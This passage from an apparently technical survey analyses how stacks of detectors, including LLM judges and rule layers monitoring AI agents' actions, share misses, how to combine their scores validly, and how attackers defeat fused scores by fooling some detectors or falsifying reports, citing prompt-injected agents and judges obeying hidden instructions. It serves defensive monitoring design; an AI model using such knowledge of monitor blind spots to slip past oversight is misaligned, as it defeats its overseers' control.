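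All four judges together missed more actions than the rule layer combined with either Haiku or Opus. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included the DeepSeek judge, which Yang ran on two of the three collections in the data, were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, and pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32.

Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 under the lenient count, mostly because the second collection used Sonnet 4.6 instead of Sonnet 5. A measured miss rate may therefore not hold when the model version changes. But pairs of the rule layer and a judge were still worth more than pairs of judges under the strict count, at 1.88 to 2.18 layers compared with 1.20 to 1.37.

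The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker than the evidence that judges fail together. Yang had too few joint misses to rule out a moderate correlation, and a formal test for independence failed. Results also differed on another team's data, 558 risky shell scripts from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. Every detector missed most of the scripts, and the overlap in misses between the rule layer and each judge was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

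### What another detector adds

A detector's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Under the strict count, the rule layer missed 13.9% of harmful actions, about the same as the four judges' average of 13.3%. Yang added either the remaining judge or the rule layer to each possible stack of three judges. Across the four stacks, the remaining judge caught a total of 22 actions that the stack had missed and the rule layer caught 86, counting an action once for each stack that missed it. For example, the three Claude judges together missed 32 actions, of which GPT-5.5 caught 13 and the rule layer caught 28.

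Improving one detector does not always improve the stack. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any of the three-judge stacks had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own but caught nine of the stacks' misses.

That doesn't make poor detectors good additions, since the full rule layer added far more than the crude list. A useful addition has to make different errors and also be competent at the relevant kind of case. On the collection that the developers had used to patch the rules, a stack of the rule layer and one judge beat a stack of two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons under the strict count. On the outside collection, where the rule layer missed more than half the harmful actions, the stack with the rule layer won only one of 12. A detector that misses half of all cases lets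 through half of what its partner misses, even if their errors are independent.

A designer choosing which detector to add should therefore count the harmful cases that the existing stack misses and the new detector catches. That requires running every candidate on the same cases and recording its verdict on each one, not just its overall score.

### Requests for review

GPT-5.5, which asked for review far more often than the other judges, had a miss rate of 1.4% under the lenient count and 9.8% under the strict one. It also seemed more independent under the lenient count, where its φ with the other judges was between 0.15 and 0.25, compared with at least 0.33 under the strict count. Adding it to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more actions, but eight of those were requests for review.

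Yang lists these as three of five conclusions that reversed. For the other two, the strict count halved the apparent benefit of pairing judges from different companies and changed the rule layer's advantage in one set of comparisons from partial to complete. Several of these are more changes of degree than reversals. An older set of verdicts shows a clearer reversal. A fourth judge added 22 catches and the rule layer 20 under the lenient count, but the judge added 21 and the rule layer 68 under the strict count.

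When people examine every request but sometimes approve harmful actions, the true miss rate lies between the two counts, and the designer has to measure how often they make that mistake.

### Correlated errors across language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes outside security. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

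This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. Agreement on errors is also uninformative for detectors that label each case either harmful or harmless, because two that both get a harmful case wrong have both called it harmless. The result is still evidence that models from different developers have come to make similar mistakes, which would make joint misses more likely.

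Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured correlation between judges directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two judges was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes, the number of independent votes whose average would be equally noisy:

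effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

With k = 9, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas Kohli's calculation for independent voters predicted fewer than one such item.

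The number of effective votes measures the noise in an average of votes, while the number of multiplication-equivalent layers measures how often all the detectors miss the same case. Two judges with φ = 0.43 have 1.40 effective votes whatever their accuracy. They have 1.32 equivalent layers if each misses 10.5% of cases, but only 1.18 if each misses 1%. Equivalent layers are the relevant measure for a stack in which any detector can stop an action.

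The errors of more capable judges may be more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average φ was 0.20 among five small open-weight models and 0.07 between a leading model and a small one.

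Mixing strong and weak judges therefore made the panel's errors more independent but did not always make its decisions more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had only 1.4 effective votes but reached 93.3% accuracy. As with Yang's rule layer on the outside collection, independence did not make up for poor individual accuracy.

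An average correlation can also hide a group of detectors that fail together. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels in another data set so that a group of judges with a shared bias were wrong on the same items. With 20% of the labels altered, decisions backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were right only 79% of the time. Yet the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. It is safer to examine each pair and group of detectors separately than to rely on one average.

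### An earlier result from intrusion detection

Network security researchers met the same limit before LLM judges were common. *TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022) trained detectors to recognise network traffic that an attacker had altered to fool an intrusion detection system. The attacker knew the system but not the added detectors. *TAD* combined the detectors' outputs by majority vote, averaging and the Dempster-Shafer rule, which combines degrees of belief and allows for each source's uncertainty.

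In the first design, three detectors read successive layers of the same neural network. On one data set, each scored about 70% on average across the attacks. Calling all traffic unaltered would score 50%. The three fusion rules scored between 69.9% and 70.7%. On a second data set, the best single detector scored 76.3% and the best fusion rule 78.3%. Debicha and colleagues concluded that the detectors were probably giving the same answer on most samples, so the fusion rules had little extra information to combine.

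In the second design, each detector received a different group of traffic features. Dempster-Shafer fusion scored 81.9% on the first data set, compared with 73.7% for the best single detector. On the second data set, it scored only slightly higher than the best single detector, 88.7% against 87.0%. Majority voting did worse than the best single detector on both, because an attack often altered features that only a few detectors received, and the rest outvoted them. The experiment suggests that giving detectors different information can matter more than choosing a more elaborate fusion rule, although using that information still requires the right rule.

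### Shared mechanisms and hard cases

Two detectors can miss the same cases because they share a flaw, such as one learned from similar training data, or because some cases are hard for any detector. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed the theory of the second cause for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their central idea was that the chance of failure varies from one input to another.

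Let θ be the chance that a detector misses a particular case, and suppose that two detectors have the same θ for each case but otherwise err independently. The chance that both miss the case is θ². Averaging over all cases gives

joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The joint miss rate therefore exceeds the product of the miss rates whenever some cases are harder than others. Suppose 8% of cases are hard, and each detector misses 80% of those and 4.5% of the rest. Each detector then misses 10.5% of all cases, and 5.3% get past both. These figures almost match those for Haiku and Opus, even though the example assumes no shared flaw.

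A shared flaw can produce nearly the same figures. Suppose both judges always miss one kind of attack that makes up 4.8% of cases, and each independently misses 6% of the rest. Each then misses 10.5% of all cases, and both miss 5.1%. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the judges' individual and joint miss rates alone. They also need an outside measure of difficulty, and the answer depends heavily on which one they choose.

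| Study | Measure of a case's difficulty | Effect of allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | How many of the other two judges missed it | Accounts for 54% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses |
| Yang | The same, with the rule layer included | Accounts for 32% to 48% |
| Kohli | Disagreement among 100 people | Accounts for 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main data set |
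| Hossain and colleagues | Errors by small open-weight models | Leaves φ between leading models at 0.47 on one data set and lowers it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | How easily the unprotected model gave a harmful answer | Removes 71% of the association between most pairs of safeguards under attack |

The percentages describe different quantities, so they are not estimates of one common share. Each measure of difficulty also has its own bias. If all four of Yang's judges share a flaw, the other two will miss the same cases as the pair under study, and the calculation will count the flaw as difficulty. Including the rule layer has the opposite problem, because its misses are weak evidence of what is hard for a judge. Human disagreement does not identify cases that are easy for people but confusing for every language model. Small models may also be a poor guide to what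 is hard for leading models, because the two groups share few errors.

Yang also tested whether disguised commands help explain why judges miss the same actions. Two judges both missed actions containing encoded or indirect commands no more often than other actions of similar difficulty, and if anything less often. The test was weak because few such actions caused joint misses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that they share errors too. It lists possible reasons, including overly literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but concludes that the data cannot distinguish between them.

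When raters disagree, a third possibility is that the reference label is wrong. Two detectors that both judge a mislabeled case correctly will seem to fail together. This probably explains little of the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found, since randomly reversing up to 10% of their labels changed the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. Systematic labeling errors could have a larger effect.

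The remedy depends on why the detectors miss the same actions. Replacing one judge with another kind of detector should help if the judges share a flaw, but not if the new detector reads the same text and that text lacks the information needed to judge the action. In that case, the system has to supply more context. Yang's rule layer caught 28 of the 32 actions that all three Claude judges missed, so most of those actions were not hard for every detector. On the RedCode-Exec scripts, however, difficulty accounted for 76% to 91% of the excess joint misses between the rule layer and a judge under the lenient count.

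## Rules that stay valid when detectors are dependent

Dependence also changes how many harmless cases a stack flags. If any one detector can raise the alarm, dependence reduces the number of flagged cases because the detectors' false alarms overlap. It has the opposite effect on a rule that adds up evidence, because such a rule is built on the assumption that several high scores on one harmless case are a rare coincidence. They are common when the detectors react to the same harmless features.

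### Stouffer's rule with correlated scores

Take again the five detectors that each return a p-value of 0.1. Their z-scores add up to 6.41. Over harmless cases, the sum of n z-scores with pairwise correlation ρ has a standard deviation of

√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the detectors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is √5, or 2.24, and the combined p-value is 0.002, as before. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation is √15, or 3.87. The sum is then only 1.65 standard deviations above its average of zero, and the p-value is 0.049.

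A system designed for five independent detectors and a 1% false positive rate acts when the sum of their scores exceeds 5.20. If the scores are jointly normal, its real false positive rate is 4.1% when ρ is 0.2 and 9.0% when ρ is 0.5. If the detectors are copies of one another, the rate is 14.9%.

Raising the threshold restores the 1% false-positive rate but makes the system less sensitive to weak signals. For example, an attack might raise each z-score by 1 on average without changing the spread or correlation. With ρ at 0.5, the original threshold would catch 48% of such attacks, and the corrected threshold of 9.01 would catch 15%. At the same 1% false-positive rate, a single detector would catch 9%, and an unlimited number of detectors with this correlation would catch only 18%.

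*Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem with Fisher's rule. In simulations with 50 and 200 correlated p-values, using the threshold for independent p-values pushed the false positive rate above the intended 1%, and the rate rose quickly as the correlation increased. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2021) points out that a rule of this kind also tests whether the p-values are independent. An alarm may therefore mean that the case is harmful, or only that the detectors are not independent.

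To correct the threshold, a designer needs to know how the detectors correlate on harmless cases, which can differ from how their misses correlate. In Yang's study, the rule layer's misses were almost uncorrelated with those of the four main judges, but its false alarms correlated with the DeepSeek judge's (φ = 0.30).

A designer who can run every detector on the same large collection of harmless cases can compute the fused score for each case and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them, without estimating any correlations. The designer has to repeat this whenever one detector changes. It isn't possible if separate suppliers calibrated the detectors on different data and deliver only p-values. The designer then needs a rule that is valid under any dependence between the detectors.

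### Combining p-values under any dependence

The simplest such rule, Bonferroni's, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of detectors. With five detectors, each has at most a 0.2% chance of returning a p-value of 0.002 or less on a harmless case. The chance that at least one does so is at most 5 × 0.2% = 1%, however the detectors are related.

The mean of several p-values is not always a valid p-value. Suppose that in 10% of harmless cases, one detector's p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and a second detector returns 0.1 minus that value. In the other 90%, both return the same value, spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. Each detector is correctly calibrated on its own, but their mean is 0.05 in 10% of harmless cases, while a valid p-value would be 0.05 or lower in at most 5%. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) describes an older result that doubling the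 mean always gives a valid p-value and that no smaller factor works in general. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) notes that the factor stays at 2 even for exchangeable p-values, whose joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, such as those from repeated runs of one LLM judge.

Vovk and Wang also give factors for other kinds of mean. The table shows them applied to two sets of five p-values, one with a single strong signal and one with five weak ones.

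| Rule valid under any dependence | One 0.001 and four 0.5 | Five 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × smallest (Bonferroni) | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 2.21 × harmonic mean | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| 2.70 × geometric mean | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 2 × mean | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Largest | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When one detector gives a strong signal, dropping the assumption of independence barely changes the result. Bonferroni's rule gives 0.005, practically the same as Tippett's rule, which assumes independence. But for the five weak signals, the best result in the table is 0.10, compared with 0.002 for Stouffer's rule under independence.

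No other valid rule can improve on that 0.10. If the five detectors are copies of one another, they all return 0.1 or less in 10% of harmless cases, so a rule that combined five values of 0.1 into a smaller p-value would raise too many false alarms. A rule that must remain valid for copies therefore can't count agreement between detectors as extra evidence, even though agreement is the main sign of a low-signal attack.

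Chen and colleagues measure this loss with a ratio they call the "price for validity", which is the threshold a rule can use for independent p-values divided by the one it needs under any dependence. Fisher's rule is equivalent to thresholding the geometric mean of the p-values. For five detectors and a 1% false positive rate, that threshold is 0.098 under independence and 0.0037 under any dependence, a ratio of about 26. For 50 p-values, Chen and colleagues calculate ratios of 70 for the geometric mean, 6.7 for the harmonic mean and 1.005 for Bonferroni's rule.

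Some rules stay valid under common kinds of dependence but not under every kind. Simes's rule multiplies the k-th smallest of n p-values by n/k, for each k from 1 to n, and takes the lowest result. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, its false positive rate stayed within the 1% target at every positive correlation they tried. It gives 0.005 for the single strong signal and 0.10 for the five weak ones. Vovk and colleagues prove that a rule valid under every kind of dependence can never give a lower value than Simes's if it treats all detectors alike.

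The Cauchy combination test needs the same threshold whether the p-values are independent or identical, but its false positive rate can slightly exceed the target when they are partly dependent. The 2025 paper *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* notes that when the detectors' most extreme scores rarely coincide, tests of this type have no advantage over Bonferroni's rule as the threshold becomes very strict.

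*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies rules that are valid under any dependence to a real stack of detectors. It checks whether a prompt falls outside the field that a specialised language model was trained for, and computes a p-value from each of several of the model's layers. The layers all process the same prompt, so assuming that their p-values are independent would be hard to justify.

### E-values and Markov's inequality

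An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average over harmless cases is at most 1. Suppose a system acts when the e-value is at least 100. If more than 1% of harmless cases reached 100, the average would exceed 0.01 × 100 = 1 even if all the others scored zero, so the false positive rate can't exceed 1%. In general, by Markov's inequality, acting when the e-value is at least 1/α keeps the false positive rate at or below α.

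Likelihood ratios are e-values. For a yes-or-no detector with false positive rate f and assumed miss rate m, the e-value is (1 − m)/f after an alarm and m/(1 − f) after no alarm. The average over harmless cases is

f × (1 − m)/f + (1 − f) × m/(1 − f) = (1 − m) + m = 1

With a false positive rate f of 1% and a miss rate m of 10%, an alarm gives an e-value of 90 and no alarm gives 0.10. The miss rate cancels out of the average, so the limit on false alarms holds even if an attacker makes the detector miss far more often. The false positive rate must still be accurate.

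A designer can also convert a p-value into an e-value. Vovk and Wang (2020) show in *E-values* that any decreasing function of p works if its average over the interval from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One example is 1/(2√p), which turns 0.001 into 15.8 and 0.1 into 1.58. The conversion always loses some evidence, because no such function can exceed 1/p. With 1/(2√p), reaching an e-value of 100 requires a p-value of 0.000025.

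### Why dependent e-values call for a mean

If each of five e-values averages at most 1 over harmless cases, so does their mean, even when the e-values are dependent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Their product also averages at most 1 if they are independent, but not in general.

Five e-values of 3 have a product of 243 and a mean of 3. If the alarm threshold is 100, the product triggers the alarm and the mean does not. To see when the product is justified, suppose each detector returns 3 in a third of harmless cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1. If the detectors are independent, all five return 3 in only one harmless case in 243. If they are copies, all five return 3 in a third of harmless cases, and the product triggers a false alarm each time.

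The same construction shows why the mean is the natural choice under arbitrary dependence. Take any set of e-values whose mean, a, is above 1. Detectors could return these values in random order in a share 1/a of harmless cases and all return 0 in the rest. Each detector would then average exactly 1 over harmless cases. A rule that returned more than a for this set would average more than 1 over the same cases, so its output would not be an e-value. Vovk and Wang use this argument to prove that whenever a valid rule that treats all detectors alike returns a result above 1, the mean is at least as large.

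A designer who trusts some detectors more than others can use a weighted mean, provided the weights are fixed in advance. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) uses the unweighted mean of e-values from several sensors.

Averaging e-values also explains why doubling the mean p-value is enough. For a false positive rate of α, each p-value p becomes (2/α)(1 − p/α), or 0 if p is above α. This is an e-value because it averages 1 over harmless cases. If the mean p-value is at most α/2, the mean of these e-values is at least 1/α, which by Markov's inequality happens in at most a share α of harmless cases. Vovk and colleagues show that e-values can reproduce the decisions of any p-value rule that is valid under arbitrary dependence and can't be improved on by another such rule.

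The mean has the same weakness as those rules, because it can't exceed the largest e-value. If four of five detectors return 0, the fifth has to return 500 to bring the mean to 100. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) shows that adding a random element to the test can make it more sensitive without raising the limit on false alarms. Two identical cases could then get different decisions, which may be hard to defend to the people affected.

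### Multiplying evidence in sequence

Multiplying e-values is valid even when they are not fully independent, as long as each new e-value averages at most 1 among harmless cases with the same earlier results. E-values that meet this condition are called sequential.

Yang's rule layer and DeepSeek judge illustrate how to build e-values from dependent detectors. The judge flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, or 6.9%. If it catches 90% of harmful actions, its alarm alone has an e-value of 0.90/0.069, or 13. But the judge flagged six of the 17 harmless actions that the rule layer flagged, or 35%, so its alarm after a rule-layer alarm has an e-value of only 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6. When the rule layer raises no alarm, the judge's false positive rate is 4.8% and its alarm has an e-value of about 19. Multiplying the rule layer's e-value by whichever adjusted value applies is valid, though six shared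 false alarms are too few for a reliable estimate.

The same method lets a system collect evidence over many steps. It also controls the false positives that accumulate over repeated checks. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check has a 5% false positive rate, ten independent checks will flag 40% of harmless tasks at least once.

Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, describe the method as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the case is harmless. The system starts with a capital of 1. Before each step it chooses a share λ of its capital to bet, and after seeing the new e-value, e, it updates the capital:

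new capital = old capital × (1 − λ + λe)

On harmless cases, no bet makes a profit on average, so the capital is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its current value. If the two are always equal, it is also a martingale. If the capital starts at 1 and every e-value is 3, betting everything brings it to 243 after five steps, while betting half doubles it at each step and brings it to 128 after seven. When an e-value is 0, a system that bets everything loses all its capital, while one that bets half loses only half.

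Suppose the system stops as soon as its capital reaches 100. Choosing when to stop can't make the bets profitable on average, so the average capital over harmless cases is still at most 1 at that moment. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of harmless cases ever reach 100, however long the monitoring lasts. This result, known as Ville's inequality, lets an operator check the capital after every step and stop or continue at will.

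A sequential test can also save time by stopping early. Ramdas and Wang consider a test to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% rate for each kind of error. A fixed-length test needs 280 tosses, while a sequential test needs about 139 on average. If the coin lands heads only 55% of the time, the sequential test takes 235 tosses on average and detects the bias about half the time.

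The freedom to stop at any time holds only if the decision to stop relies on information that the capital's guarantee covers. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, ran a betting process that used only a summary of the data, on random sequences of zeros and ones with nothing to detect. When they stopped it after five zeros in a row, a pattern the summary did not record, the average capital was 1.39 instead of at most 1. A stack of detectors could have the same problem if one detector's capital is valid only given its own past scores, but the system also looks at other detectors when deciding whether to stop.

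Choe and Ramdas fix this by discounting the highest capital reached so far before averaging it with the others. One suitable discount divides a large value by roughly the square of its natural logarithm, so a peak of 1,000 counts as about 21.

Estimation errors can also break the guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of monitoring language models as they solved mathematics problems. It tested single calibrated thresholds against two monitors from *E-valuator* (2025), which multiply evidence using estimated likelihood ratios. On one of the two models, the basic *E-valuator* monitor exceeded its false-alarm limit when the limit was set at 5% and at 10%. The version that allows for estimation error stayed within its limits. The simple thresholds performed about as well overall and raised correct alarms earlier, on average about halfway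 through the solution.

### No guarantee against misses

All these guarantees limit false alarms on harmless traffic, but none ensures that the system will catch an adversary. A system that never raises an alarm satisfies them all. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor only by its chance of ever raising a false alarm, and treats fast detection as a separate goal.

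The guarantee can help an attacker. If an attacker makes the detectors' outputs on attacks follow the same distribution as on harmless cases, the e-values also average at most 1 across the attacks. A system that acts only when the e-value reaches 100 then catches at most 1% of them.

Detection depends on how well the underlying scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on harmful text, the monitors caught nearly all unsafe outputs on one data set, where they used a detector trained on that data. On another data set, where they used a general-purpose safety classifier, they caught less than 80%.

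Gao found a starker example with a probe on an AI agent that read tool results containing malicious instructions. The probe usually ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones (AUROC 0.92). But at a threshold chosen for a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent had carried out the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao had required at least 40 such cases for a firm conclusion, so the result is only suggestive.

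Even the limit on false alarms holds only while harmless traffic resembles the calibration data. In the same experiment, two monitors with thresholds chosen for a 10% false positive rate raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases.

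## What a fused score still detects when some detectors are defeated

An attacker only has to fool enough detectors to keep the fused score below the threshold. The number depends on the fusion rule.

In a hypothetical system, five independent detectors produce scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on harmless cases. An attack normally raises each score by 2. The system adds the scores and acts when the sum exceeds 5.20, which happens in 1% of harmless cases. On attacks, the sum averages 10 with a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, so the system detects 98% of them.

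Now the attacker finds a variant that some detectors score as harmless, so their scores average 0 again. Each fooled detector lowers the average sum by 2.

| Detectors fooled | Average sum | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98% |
| 1 | 8 | 89% |
| 2 | 6 | 64% |
| 3 | 4 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 8% |

With three detectors fooled, the sum does worse than one working detector alone, which would catch 37% at the same false positive rate. The fooled detectors add only random noise. If the operator knew which three to ignore, the remaining two would catch 69%.

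Ten such detectors would still catch 80% of attacks with five of them fooled. This benefit depends on the detectors being independent and on the attacker having to defeat each one separately. If the five original scores have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold has to rise to 9.01. The system then detects 60% of attacks when every detector works, 22% when two are fooled and 10% when three are fooled.

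### Faking one trait out of two

Biometrics researchers have studied this problem with real attacks. Some biometric systems compare a person's face and fingerprint with stored records and fuse the two similarity scores. In risk-score terms, an impostor is a harmful case, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting the genuine user is a false positive.

In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) argued that a biometric system that combines two traits offers more points to attack, and that defeating some of its parts may be enough to defeat the whole. They were disputing a common claim that such systems are more secure because an intruder has to fake both traits.

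The early evidence came from simulations that used genuine users' scores as the scores a fake would get. This assumes that the fake is a perfect copy, which *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* (Fumera, Marcialis and Roli, 2011) pointed out is a worst case. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems* (2012) tested real fakes and confirmed that an attack on one trait can defeat a combined system, but found that the worst-case assumption can be too pessimistic.

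Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, measured how far real fakes fall short. Their scores mostly lay between those of ordinary impostors, who present their own face or finger, and those of genuine users. The model for a fake's score is

fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

where α varies from one attempt to the next. An α of 0 describes a fake that works no better than the impostor's own finger, and an α of 1 describes a perfect copy. The average α was 0.08 for the least convincing group of fake fingerprints and 0.40 for the most convincing. For faces it ranged from 0.38 to 0.91. The assumption of perfect fakes was therefore badly wrong for fingerprints but nearly right for the best photographs of faces.

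The value of α depended mainly on how the attacker made the fake and very little on the sensor or the matching software. A designer can therefore estimate α once for a kind of attack and then simulate that attack to test other systems. By varying α, the designer can also simulate attacks that nobody has built yet. Biggio and colleagues tested the model's predictions on two newer collections of fakes that they had not used to build it, and the measured error rates almost always fell within the predicted range.

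A designer of risk scores could use the same method by mixing a detector's scores on harmful cases with its scores on harmless ones. In the five-detector example, an attack that halves the rise in two of the scores lowers the average sum to 8. The system still detects 89% of such attacks, the same share as when one detector is completely fooled.

### A rule that expects an attack on one detector

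The ordinary likelihood ratio rule multiplies the two matchers' ratios, L₁ and L₂, where a high ratio points to an impostor. If a fake fingerprint matches very well, its tiny ratio can cancel strong evidence of an impostor from the face matcher. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009) extends the rule to account for this by treating successful fakes as one kind of impostor behavior.

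Suppose that half of all impostors use no fake, a quarter fake the fingerprint and a quarter fake the face. If fakes are perfect, the fooled matcher's score is equally likely for an impostor and a genuine user, so its ratio is 1. The combined ratio is then

½L₁L₂ + ¼L₁ + ¼L₂

If the face gives a ratio of 100 and the fingerprint gives 0.05, the ordinary rule returns 5 and the attack-aware rule returns 27.5. Under the attack-aware rule, the good fingerprint can reduce the evidence from the face by a factor of four at most. But if both ratios are 5, the ordinary rule returns 25 and the attack-aware rule returns only 15. The attack-aware rule is more sensitive to one strong signal but less sensitive to two weak ones, so it protects less well against low-signal attacks.

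Biggio and colleagues built a version that replaces the perfect fakes with intermediate ones, using the α values of the most convincing known fakes. They tested it on fingerprints and faces from separate collections, paired at random to create artificial users. The table shows average miss rates over 25 runs, with each rule set to reject 2% of genuine users. The last column gives ordinary impostors a weight of one half and each kind of fake a weight of one quarter.

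| Fusion rule | Ordinary impostors | Fake fingerprint | Fake face | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, intermediate fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| Sum of scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| Likelihood ratio, perfect fakes | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
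| Minimum score | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 17.6% |

The rule that prepared for perfect fakes missed more of the real fake fingerprints than the ordinary likelihood ratio, which makes no allowance for fakes. Modelling intermediate fakes reduced misses on fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy against ordinary impostors, but multiplying the two scores did better overall. The results varied so much between runs that the smaller differences in the table may mean little. Biggio and colleagues also trained a more flexible classifier on simulated fakes. It had the lowest weighted average against the strongest simulated attacks, 14.0% compared with 17.1% for the product, but missed 9.3% of the real fakes.

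They attribute the product rule's success to the tight boundary it draws around genuine users' scores, which rejects most unusual combinations, whatever caused them. They add that such a rule can do this only when the scores happen to suit it, whereas a trained rule can adapt its boundary to the data.

The minimum rule accepts a person only if both scores are high enough, so a low score from either matcher is enough to reject them. It corresponds to the maximum rule for risk scores. To avoid rejecting too many genuine users, the minimum rule has to set a low threshold for each score. Many impostors then clear both thresholds, so the rule is not the most resistant to fakes.

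Most of the rules were more vulnerable to fake fingerprints than to fake faces. The fingerprint matcher was more accurate than the face matcher, and once an attacker fools it, impostors' scores overlap much more with those of genuine users. An attacker may therefore gain the most by defeating the detector that contributes most in normal operation.

### Falsified reports

A fooled detector returns a score typical of a harmless case, but an attacker who controls a detector can choose its score. For example, malware could alter the logs that a machine sends to a monitoring system, or an LLM judge could follow an instruction hidden in the text it is judging. Sensor-network researchers call a detector under an attacker's control Byzantine, after a puzzle in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors. They call the component that combines the sensors' reports the fusion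 centre.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, showed that such a centre can learn nothing once half the sensors are Byzantine. In their model, every sensor raises an alarm with probability d when there is something to detect and f when there is not. A share α of the sensors reverse their reports, and the centre doesn't know which ones. The probability that a given report is an alarm is then

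- (1 − α)d + α(1 − d) when there is something to detect
- (1 − α)f + α(1 − f) when there is not

The difference between the two is (1 − 2α)(d − f), which is zero when α is ½. Every possible set of reports is then equally likely in both situations, so by Bayes' rule the reports leave the centre's prior beliefs unchanged, and no fusion rule can use them to tell the two situations apart.

If more than half the sensors always reversed their reports, the centre could recover some information by reversing them back. The attacker can prevent this by having those sensors reverse only some of their reports. An attacker who controls 80% of the sensors needs each of them to reverse 62.5% of its reports.

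Performance deteriorates well before the limit. If d is 90% and f is 10%, reversing 20% of the reports changes these rates to 74% and 26%, and reversing 40% changes them to 58% and 42%. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) measures the damage by how fast the error probability falls as the network grows. By that measure, the centre needs about 4 times as many sensors to compensate for 20% reversed reports and about 39 times as many for 40%.

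The best k for a k-of-n vote also changes when some reports are false. With 15 of these sensors, a 1% prior chance that there is something to detect and equal costs for both kinds of error, the centre should require 9 alarms if no reports are reversed, 10 if 20% are and all 15 if 40% are. Each alarm is weaker evidence when some are false, so it takes more of them to outweigh the low prior. A designer who knows only an upper limit on the share of bad sensors can design for that limit. Kailkhura and colleagues show that the error probability then falls at least as fast if the actual share is smaller.

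The 50% figure applies only if the bad sensors lie in both directions. If a bad sensor invents an alarm with probability a and suppresses one with probability b, the difference between the two alarm rates is

(1 − α(a + b))(d − f)

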